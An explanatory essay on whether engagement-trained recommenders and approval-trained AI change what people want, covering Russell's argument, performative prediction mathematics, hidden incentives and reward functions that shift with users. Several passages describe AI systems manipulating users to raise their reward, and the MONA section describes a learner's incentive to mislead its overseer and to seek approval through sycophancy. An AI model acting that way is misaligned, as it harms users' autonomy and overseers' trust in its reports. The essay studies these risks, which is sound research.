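# Do Optimizers That Shape Their Own Data Change What People Want? Theory, Experiments and Implications for AI

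## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

A recommender system is software that selects or orders content for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react. Recommenders fill social media feeds, choose the next video, and suggest songs, news articles and products. Most learn from engagement, meaning measured reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. What a recommender shows people affects how they react, so it partly produces the data it learns from. Since the late 2010s, AI safety researchers have debated whether this loop leads recommenders to change what people want in ways that make them easier to predict or please. The same worry applies to language models trained on users' approval.

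Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown. Russell argued that such an algorithm does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing them what they already like, because it can then keep supplying items they will click. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to push users towards extremes. He counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

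Russell repeated the argument in a World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?* (2022). He said that each nudge is small, but hundreds of nudges a day can move a person's beliefs, preferences and opinions a long way. The claim began as a deduction about what an optimizer would do. Algorithms have learned to do this, he said, "according to the mathematical models that we've built". The records that could confirm it, trillions of events a week, are held by the companies, and researchers can't access them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, states that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

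Zach Freitas-Groff had already asked for the evidence in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021). He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but he doubted that existing ones did, partly because he expected any gain from changing people to be lost in noise. A commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them.

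Later work has given this rival explanation a mechanism. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization (2025)* assumes that users favour items near the top of a ranking and prefer like-minded content, that those with extreme views engage more actively, and that the ranking promotes whatever attracts clicks. Under these assumptions, rewarding engagement is enough to amplify extremism, even if no part of the ranking algorithm exploits the fact that people change.

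Both explanations predict extreme content in the feed, and reallyeli accepted that this content might make people more radical, in a self-reinforcing cycle. The explanations differ on why training favours an algorithm that behaves this way. In the same thread, reallyeli asked whether training would still select an algorithm that promotes extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable, and guessed that it would. If so, immediate clicks explain the result, and Russell's mechanism adds nothing. Freitas-Groff suggested a different experiment, in which one group uses a recommender and another does not, and researchers then put both in the same environment to see whose choices are easier to predict. That would show whether people had changed, but not whether the change had helped shape the algorithm.

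### How a recommender learns from reactions

When someone opens a feed, the software predicts their reaction to each item in a pool of candidates and puts the most promising at the top. The predictions draw on what the user has posted or interacted with online, and on details such as age, job, location and marital status, according to Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). The platform logs what the user does next, and engineers add the log to the training data and refit the model. The refitted model selects somewhat different items, and people react to those in turn.

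Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out the version that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The system's input at each step is a summary of recent reactions, for instance a user's clicks in each content category over the last hour, six hours and day. Its action is to recommend an item or a bundle of items. Its reward is an engagement measure such as a click. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so that the system maximizes the expected value of

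r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present recommendation, r₁ for the next, and so on. With γ at 0 the system is myopic: only the immediate reaction counts. With γ close to 1 it is long-horizon, and a recommendation that earns nothing today can pay for itself through clicks next week. Neither the input nor the reward contains a direct measurement of the user's mind. A change of mind affects the score only through what the user does.

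### Four things that can change

A person who clicks differently this month than last month may have changed in several ways, or not at all. Exposure is what the person sees, and behaviour is what they do. Beliefs are what they take to be true, including what they expect an item to contain. A preference is what they would choose from a fixed set of options with fixed information, and a preference shift is a change in that choice over time.

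In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) gives an everyday example. A friend is being tested for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read and watch everything you can about it. The results are reassuring and you move on, but your feed may keep showing you material about the illness. Suppose a user opened two videos about an illness in one fortnight and twenty in the next. Four different histories could have led to the same twenty clicks.

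| What changed | What happened | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed offered ten times as many such videos, and the user opened the same share as before | Compare the clicks with the number of videos on offer |
| Beliefs | A friend is awaiting results, and the user thinks the videos contain something important | Tell the user that the results are fine, and see whether the clicks stop |
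| Behaviour alone | The user has slipped into tapping whatever comes up next | Ask for a deliberate choice from a list |
| Preferences | The user has come to enjoy medical stories | Offer the list from a month ago, with the same information, and see whether the choice differs |

A platform can check the first history from its own logs, if they include the videos the user ignored. Checking the others requires an intervention, or at least asking the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a similar point with two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical until the system recommends an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to open.

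Platforms tend to infer what users want from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider this a mistaken foundation, noting that many users seem to regret the time they spend on the platforms. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) also notes the simpler problem that people can choose only from the options in front of them. Stanford researchers (2026) found that the "For You" feed on the social network X favoured posts that clashed with users' stated values over posts that matched them. They point to ranking by engagement, since people react more to content they disagree with.

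New experience also complicates the evidence, because people do not know all their own tastes. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he could not say whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, because he had never eaten it. If a recommender serves someone durian videos and the person then buys the fruit every week, the system may have created a taste or found latent demand, a taste that the person already had but that the system had not yet detected or served. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried (2026)* models the process as preference discovery, in which consumption generates the data from which people infer what they value. Varied exposure lets them learn, but when they see only similar items, new experiences become redundant and learning can fail. A narrow feed might therefore leave a person's choices unchanged because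 they have nothing different to compare.

The literature does not always separate these categories. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which suits a model in which any of them can drive clicks. In the 2021 thread, another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, doubted that the line between information and preference is sharp, and asked whether a disagreement over abortion would count as one or the other. The objection is fair for moral and political views, but weaker for music or film, where an experimenter can present the same songs or films to the same people twice.

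### Five links between a feed and a changed person

Russell's claim is a chain, and evidence for one link is easily taken for evidence of the whole. It requires that:

1. deploying the system changes the data that people produce;
2. part of this change is a change in people's preferences;
3. the change in preferences raises the system's score;
4. the training procedure can detect the gain and act on it;
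5. the change lasts, and is one that the person would not endorse.

The least controversial part of the claim is that deploying a system changes the data, which a branch of machine learning theory studies formally as performativity. But data can change without any individual changing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates a change in who uses a system from a change in what a given user likes. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its average reader becomes more extreme, and its predictions about readers may improve, although nobody's opinions have changed. Studies therefore have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

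Evidence of a preference shift also needs a comparison group, since tastes drift anyway. The strongest design assigns people to different feeds at random and later gives everyone the same choices with the same information. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, divide the feedback loop between users and recommender systems into what a user engages with, what the system shows and what the user thinks. They found some evidence for each link between the three, though the effects were often small or dependent on context, and they found no study that joined the links into a complete loop. A small average effect could still hide large effects on a few people, or effects that build up slowly.

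Russell argues that changed preferences would raise the score because extreme people are predictable. Carroll and colleagues give two other reasons in the 2022 paper. A platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Stray and colleagues report findings that count against the idea that extremists consume mostly one-sided content. Strong partisans appear more likely than moderates to engage with the other side's content, and one study found that, within a given month, the share of people who also went to the *New York Times* site was twice as high among users of white supremacist sites as among Yahoo! News readers. But someone who dependably clicks on both sides may still be easy to predict. The direct test of Russell's explanation is whether a platform's prediction errors for the same person shrink as that person's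 views change.

The dispute between Russell and reallyeli is about whether training can detect and use such a gain. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner could learn this with enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the learner behaves that way. A system might radicalize people and perform better as a result even though its training procedure does not detect the connection. Stray and colleagues sketch a programme of three experiments on a video platform, lasting perhaps six months, that would measure the extremity of recommended videos, the chance that users watch at least two minutes of them, and users' sympathy for violent radicalization. Success would establish a feedback loop between people and the recommender but would not rule out the rival explanation.

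Researchers can test whether a change lasts by measuring again after the exposure ends. It is harder to test whether people endorse the change, because it has also shaped the person judging it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine another Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, optimized for her future satisfaction, instead soothes her worries about health, and she ends up content with her old diet. She then approves of the change, though she might have been horrified by it beforehand. Their second example is a man who would never want a system to show him conspiracy theories but who, once he believed them, would always want it to. No policy is best by both his earlier and later standards, and they call such cases normatively ambiguous.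 Russell similarly observed that social media users who have adopted extreme views think they were deluded before.

One partial remedy is to ask people about their meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking again, after a change, whether they approve of it. If the earlier and later answers agree, that would be good evidence that users endorse the change. If they conflict, somebody has to decide whether the earlier or later self has authority, because measurement can't settle that.

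### When influence becomes manipulation

Many writers describe Russell's scenario as manipulation, a narrower term than preference shift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in Mineo (2026), *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny.

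These definitions presuppose some way of recognizing manipulation by software. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues reviews four tests, each with a weakness.

- **Incentive.** Does influencing the person increase the reward that the system receives in training? An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, and a system with random settings could, in principle, behave manipulatively without one.
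- **Intent.** Can an observer understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective? The test excludes accidents and makes no claim about consciousness, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.
- **Covertness.** Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change him or her? Few users understand how a feed works, so nearly every recommender passes this test to some degree. *Strengthening the EU AI Act (2023)* objects from the other direction that guilt trips can manipulate people quite openly.
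- **Harm.** Would the person have been better off without the influence? The answer depends on the comparison, which might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all, and on contested judgements about which changes are bad.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which lies in a resulting belief or action that damages the person's interests. The European Union's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes. Its Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

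Together, the tests suggest a demanding definition. A recommender manipulates a user when its training rewards influencing that user, it influences them systematically, and the influence evades or exploits their deliberation in a way that harms them. The harm may be the loss of autonomy itself.

A preference shift alone meets none of these conditions. Reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, as Russell remarked, and so do travel and university. Some researchers have proposed counting any significant change in preference, or any intentional influence, as manipulation. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn faster. The software has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive, yet a student can knowingly ask for it.

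## The mathematics of predictions that change what they predict

Russell's argument starts from the fact that deploying a recommender changes the data people produce. Economists faced the same problem long before recommenders existed. In their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still be accurate. Suppose publishing a forecast of 40% for a candidate leads to a vote of 46%, and publishing 60% leads to a vote of 54%. If the vote responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast between 40% and 60% will come true after it is published.

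*Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning. Its framework covers any model whose predictions affect what it predicts, from credit scores to recommendations.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let z stand for one data point, such as the features of a video and the time a visitor spent watching it. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that people will produce while that model is in use. Standard theory assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a data point, for instance by the squared error of its prediction. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

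PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ affects both the predictions and the data, "the best model" can mean two things. A model is performatively stable if no other model fits the data produced by its deployment better. Engineers who retrain a stable model on fresh data get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would produce if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never reveal a reason to change them, even when a different model would have a lower loss once deployed.

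Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends on the prediction. Some coins lean towards heads, and others lean equally far towards tails. Suppose that a heads-leaning coin, left alone, lands heads 70% of the time, and that its true chance of heads rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the prediction is above 50%. Their formulas then give these results for the heads-leaning coins.

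| Model | Predicted chance of heads | True chance after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to coins left alone | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions, which are further from the truth than the stable model's. But the exaggeration makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This is a simple case of Russell's mechanism, in which a predictor can do better by making its subject more predictable.

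Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering performative risk. Write R(θ, φ) for the average loss of model θ on data produced under an earlier model φ. Then

PR(θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)].

Learning lowers R(θ, φ), the loss on data already collected. Steering lowers the difference in brackets by moving people towards behaviour that the new model predicts better. If the stable coin model is already in use, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944 on the existing data, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, so an engineer who looked only at that data would reject the optimal model. Once the optimal model is in use, steering lowers its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

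### When retraining settles down

Firms usually deal with shifting data by retraining, the familiar cycle of logging reactions and refitting the model. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealized version, repeated risk minimization, in which each new model is the best fit to the data produced under the last one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

They prove that this process converges if three conditions hold and the influence of the model is weak enough.

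- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the data produced under them differ by at most εd. The measure of difference between data sets is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the points of one to obtain the other.
- **Smoothness, β.** When a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β. A similar limit applies when the parameters move.
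- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction, so there is a single, well-defined best fit.

Retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/β. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this shifts the best fit by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between two models by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, the gap shrinks every round and all starting points lead to the same model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the gap about a thousandfold.

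Under related conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z, any stable model is within 2L_zε/γ of any optimal model. A firm whose predictions have little influence therefore gains little by anticipating that influence.

The theorem fails if any of its conditions is dropped. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Outcomes commonly jump like this where people act on a cut-off. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the students' actual chances jump at that threshold. A feed with ten places also has a cut-off, between the tenth and eleventh items.

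### Strong influence and stable signals

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes up the case in which a model's influence is large. He assumes that some part of each outcome does not depend on the model. If h is the deployed prediction for an item, the average outcome is

αf* + bh,

where f* is the stable signal, such as the quality of a video, α is its weight, and b is the strength of the feedback from prediction to outcome. Hardt calls the feedback β, but it is unrelated to the smoothness constant above.

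Suppose visitors would watch a video for 10 minutes if the platform's prediction had no effect, so f* = 10 and α = 1. The platform displays videos with long predicted watch times more prominently, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of watching, so b = 0.5. If the platform first predicts 10 minutes, visitors watch for 15. Retraining raises the prediction to 15, and visitors watch for 17.5. The next predictions are 17.5 and 18.75, and the series approaches 20, where prediction and outcome agree. The platform's own prediction accounts for 10 of those 20 minutes.

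With b = 1.2, each predicted minute adds more than a minute of watching. The predictions run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing without limit. A penalty on large predictions restores convergence. The platform minimizes the squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, which divides every new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the predictions run 10, 14.7, 18.4, 21.4 and tend to

10 / (1 + 0.5 − 1.2) ≈ 33.3.

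In general, the series converges if the size of b is below 1 + δ. Engineers normally use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

But the predictions are inaccurate. When the platform predicts 33.3 minutes, visitors watch for 50. The predictions do preserve the proportion between videos. For a video worth 5 minutes on its merits, the prediction settles at 16.7, half the figure for the first video. Hardt describes this as convergence to the direction of the stable signal. A ranking needs only the order of the videos, so it can be right even when every predicted watch time is wrong.

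Engineers can use the same model to measure the feedback. In the first example, the prediction rises by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, and dividing the second increase by the first gives b = 0.5. Three successive predictions are therefore enough to calculate both b and the final value of 20, without waiting for the series to converge. With a penalty, b is this ratio multiplied by 1 + δ.

A platform that needs only a ranking can also rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the ranking signal then converges to f* however strong the positive feedback is, unless it starts at the exact opposite of f*. If 90% of a click depends on the display ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining still leads the platform to rank items by quality, but slowly, with a measure of the remaining error shrinking by at least a tenth each round. The arithmetic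 is similar for language models trained partly on their own output. If people write 10% of the text in each round and the previous model generates the rest, the gap between the model and human text also shrinks by a tenth each round, assuming unlimited data and a perfect fit.

These results depend on the feedback being the same for every item. Hardt also considers feedback that varies between items, which can change their order. For example, if one video is worth 10 minutes with feedback of 0.2 and another is worth 8 minutes with feedback of 0.6, their predictions without a penalty settle at 12.5 and 20, so the worse video ranks higher. Material that people watch mainly because it is shown to them would benefit from this.

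Hardt also assumes that the stable signal does not depend on the model, but whether recommendations change tastes is the point in dispute. Hardt allows the signal to drift over time and shows that retraining follows it. If visitors slowly came to like a genre more, so that its videos held them for 15 minutes instead of 10, the predictions in the first example would settle at 30 instead of 20, whether the recommender or something else had changed the visitors. Convergence is therefore not evidence that people's tastes have stayed the same.

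### Stability without weak influence

Hardt's result assumes a simple form of influence. Without such an assumption, a single stable model is hard to find when influence is strong. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the ratio εβ/γ rises just above 1, the general problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Researchers believe no efficient method exists for finding one. The problem remains this hard even with squared error and linear influence, if the parameters must stay within bounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a penalty strong enough to bring the ratio below 1 may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

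In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the obstacle by letting the platform pick at random from several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They show that many ordinary learning algorithms generate a stable mixture, without assuming anything about how people respond to predictions.

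The proof uses regret, the difference between a learner's total loss and that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each data point, has this property for convex losses. A platform can run such an algorithm, keep all the models it produces and choose among them with equal probability. The average regret then limits how far this mixture is from stability. In the example where forecasts flipped between 0 and 1, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest batch moves them ever closer to one half. Here the mixture also approaches the optimal forecast.

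Here, comparing models in hindsight means evaluating another model on the same data, without accounting for how people would have behaved under that model. A stable mixture can therefore have a large influence on people, and a much better model may exist.

The method may also require many deployments, which are often scarcer than data. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a procedure that needs fewer deployments. For convex losses, the number is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. When εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the mixture also gives a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo call the older restrictions on influence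 "patently false in practice", so the cases that need a mixture are not unusual.

The strength of influence still matters for other guarantees. Conformal prediction methods attach a range to each prediction and are designed to guarantee that these ranges contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee this at equilibrium once the data's sensitivity to the predictor, measured by changes in the probabilities of events, reaches 1.

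### How far a platform can steer people

How much a firm could gain by steering depends on how much its actions can change what people do. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and let z_f(u) be what the same user would do if the firm took action f. Performative power P is the largest value, over all the actions available to the firm, of

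the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist is a chosen measure of distance. An investigator decides which users, actions and outcomes to consider. To study radical content, for example, z(u) could be the time that a viewer spends on it. P would then be the largest average change in viewing time that the platform could cause by changing its recommendations.

Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power, P, limits how much a firm can gain by steering. A firm that simply fits a model to existing data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the lowest possible. If P is zero, the firm gains nothing by steering. If P is large, it might gain, but the bound does not guarantee it. In their simplified market model, power is greatest when a monopoly can tailor its decisions to each person, and it falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

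They took a measurement from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, which compared adverts whose auction scores put them just above or just below the cut-off for the top position. Moving from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, about 21% of the average click rate in second place. A search engine can do more than swap two adverts, so its performative power over these clicks is at least 0.0048. Extending the result from single adverts to the whole population assumes that what one person sees does not affect what another person clicks.

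In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) later ran their own experiment. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that arranged their results at random for each search. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 queries. Moving the top Google result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with adverts or shopping boxes, clicks fell by an average of 66% on queries where Google normally shows such elements. The group was small, but each person made many searches and saw several arrangements.

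Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that position would not affect clicks if stable preferences alone determined them. A change in preferences is not a plausible explanation either, since people's tastes do not change with every random draw. Position affects clicks because people have limited attention and trust the search engine's ordering. A platform can therefore have considerable power over behaviour without changing what anyone wants. Hardt and colleagues also distinguish power from harm, since showing that a firm has used its power to hurt people takes further argument.

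### What the distribution map leaves out

The distribution map shows that the data moved, but not why. In the first watch-time example, the extra 10 minutes might come from a better position on the page, from visitors' belief that the platform picked something worthwhile, or from an acquired taste. Each could give b = 0.5, and the predictions would follow the same path to 20. One way to tell these causes apart would be to return the video to its old position. If only position mattered, watch time would fall to 10 minutes at once, whereas an acquired taste would keep it higher for a while.

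The basic framework cannot represent that second result. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever a firm deploys it. But if a year of recommendations had changed people's tastes, redeploying last year's model would not reproduce last year's data. Other researchers have extended the framework to data that depend on earlier models, and Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures covers data that depend on the whole history of deployment. These versions can represent a lasting effect but do not identify its cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the framework also omits what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates and changes the categories they fall into.

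Retraining does not search for influence either, because each round fits the current data and ignores the benefit of having shifted them. Suppose a firm found and deployed the optimal coin model, which predicts heads 83.3% of the time. The data would then show heads 76.7% of the time, so the retrained model would predict 76.7%. The next would predict 75.3%, and later models would approach the stable 75%, undoing the steering. A stable recommender may still influence people greatly, as the watch-time example shows, but retraining did not select it for that influence. Whether another training procedure could learn to exploit auto-induced distributional shift depends on the incentives it creates.

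Besides retraining their models, firms run A/B tests, in which they give different models to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Hardt and colleagues count this as a way of optimizing the loss after deployment, because each group's data reflect the model it received. A model can therefore do better in an A/B test by making its users easier to predict, provided that this effect appears before the test ends.

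## When a learning system has an incentive to change people

Two firms could score their recommenders on the same clicks and get different behaviour if only one firm's training procedure accounts for how today's recommendations affect next month's clicks.

### Incentives that no learner acts on

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed, meaning that the learner would not learn the behaviour it rewards even with unlimited capacity and experience. For example, a predictor would do better on its final test if it had memorized the answers, but engineers keep the test data out of training. If each prediction is scored separately during training, a news recommender can't learn that driving away unpredictable readers would raise its accuracy, because the departures affect only later data.

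An incentive may also be revealed but not pursued. The connection between a recommendation and its delayed effect may be too hard to learn from the available data, or another strategy, such as better prediction, may work better. From the outside, this looks the same as a hidden incentive, and either situation can last for years. A larger model or more data may be enough for a learner to start pursuing a revealed incentive. A hidden incentive stays unused however capable the learner becomes, but a change in the training method can reveal it even if the score stays the same. In simple tests by Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer training loop that copied the most successful learners was often enough to reveal the incentive.

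### A worked example

Suppose a recommender can show one of two items. Users click on item A with probability 0.10, and seeing it leaves them unchanged. They click on item B with probability 0.09, but each showing of B raises the probability of every later click, on either item, by 0.001. Showing B instead of A therefore costs 0.01 clicks now and gains 0.001 clicks on each later impression. If n later impressions count, the net gain is

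0.001n − 0.01,

which is positive once n exceeds 10.

A myopic learner shows A every time. For a long-horizon learner with discount factor γ, the later impressions have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so B is the better choice if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the learner instead maximizes total clicks over exactly 100 impressions, it does best by showing B 89 times and then A 11 times. This averages 14.0 clicks, compared with 10 for showing A throughout. By the end, the user's chance of clicking on A has risen from 10% to 18.9%.

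The calculation does not depend on why the click probability rises. B might give users a taste for a new genre or only get them into the habit of tapping. The system has an incentive to raise later clicks, and changing preferences is one way to do that.

An A/B test can also reveal this incentive without a long-horizon learner. Suppose a firm compares the clicks per user of two fixed models, one that shows only A and one that shows only B. If each user sees 20 items, the A model gets 2.00 clicks and the B model gets 1.99. If each user sees 100 items, the A model gets 10 and the B model gets 13.95. The two are level at 21 items, so any longer test favours the B model, which changes its users, even though neither model plans ahead.

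Freitas-Groff expected gains of this kind to be lost in noise. Showing B once raises the user's chance of clicking on A from 10% to 10.1%. An experimenter would need about 720,000 impressions in each of two groups to detect that difference at two standard errors. That is too many for a small website, but not for a company that logs trillions of events a week. A learner working from ordinary logs has a harder task, because it must trace the gain to one of hundreds of earlier recommendations. Noise is therefore an obstacle, but more data and better experiments reduce it.

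### Influence without an incentive

Myopic training removes the reason to show B in this example, but a myopic recommender can still change people. Suppose users click on B with probability 0.11 instead of 0.09. A myopic learner now shows B every time, because B gives a higher immediate reward. After 100 showings, the user's chance of clicking on B has risen to 0.21. The learner would have shown B even if showing it did not change users. This is the pattern reallyeli suggested for extreme political content.

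In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) removed a simulated news recommender's incentive to change users' interests. Those interests drifted more slowly, but they still changed as a side effect of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever they see, so it can't show how large the effect is in real people, but it does show that removing an incentive to influence people doesn't necessarily prevent the influence.

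*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) includes a model in which the platform's recommendations are fixed. Users who consume at a steady rate drift furthest from their original opinions, while those who keep cutting back return to them. The steady users also consume the most, so the platform earns the most from them. A link between opinion change and revenue is therefore weak evidence that a system learned to change opinions.

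Nor is a shorter horizon always safer. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, separate three effects of lengthening it:

- The learner can discover forms of influence that take several steps.
- There is more time for influence to repay its initial cost, as with item B.
- Long-term costs of influence begin to count against it.

Clickbait illustrates the last effect. Suppose users click on item C with probability 0.12, but each showing disappoints them and lowers every later click probability by 0.001. A myopic learner shows C instead of A. If the learner counts more than 20 later impressions, showing C instead of A loses more expected clicks than it gains. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

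Firms also have an ordinary commercial reason to look further ahead. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) studies a service that does not know which type of user it is serving and can lose users by recommending the wrong thing. A myopic policy always shows the category with the best immediate prospects. The paper proves that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor. A firm that used a myopic policy could therefore do much worse, depending on its users.

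*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep some foresight. The learner optimizes only its current step, but its reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The forecast must not depend on the action's observed consequences. The paper proves that the learner then has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. In the example, it would learn to show B only if the overseer expected the later effects to be worthwhile. The learner would still have an incentive to mislead the overseer, and the method does not prevent sycophancy, which can earn approval in a single step.

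### When the standard of judgement changes

So far the score has been clicks. Suppose instead that a designer sincerely wants to satisfy users, whose preferences the system can change. Reinforcement learning normally describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward MDP by adding a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. At each step the system takes an action a, and the next state of the world s and of the person θ follow together:

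(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) drawn from T(· | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), so the same event can have different rewards under different values of θ. The variable θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The framework therefore applies to a change in any of these but does not distinguish between them.

One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. By his present preferences, his AI assistant should give him the encouragement he needs. But life as a poet would change him, and he would come to dislike it, so that by his later preferences each further period as a poet is worth −10. Better information would not remove the conflict, because his present and later preferences disagree about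 the encouragement even when all the facts are known.

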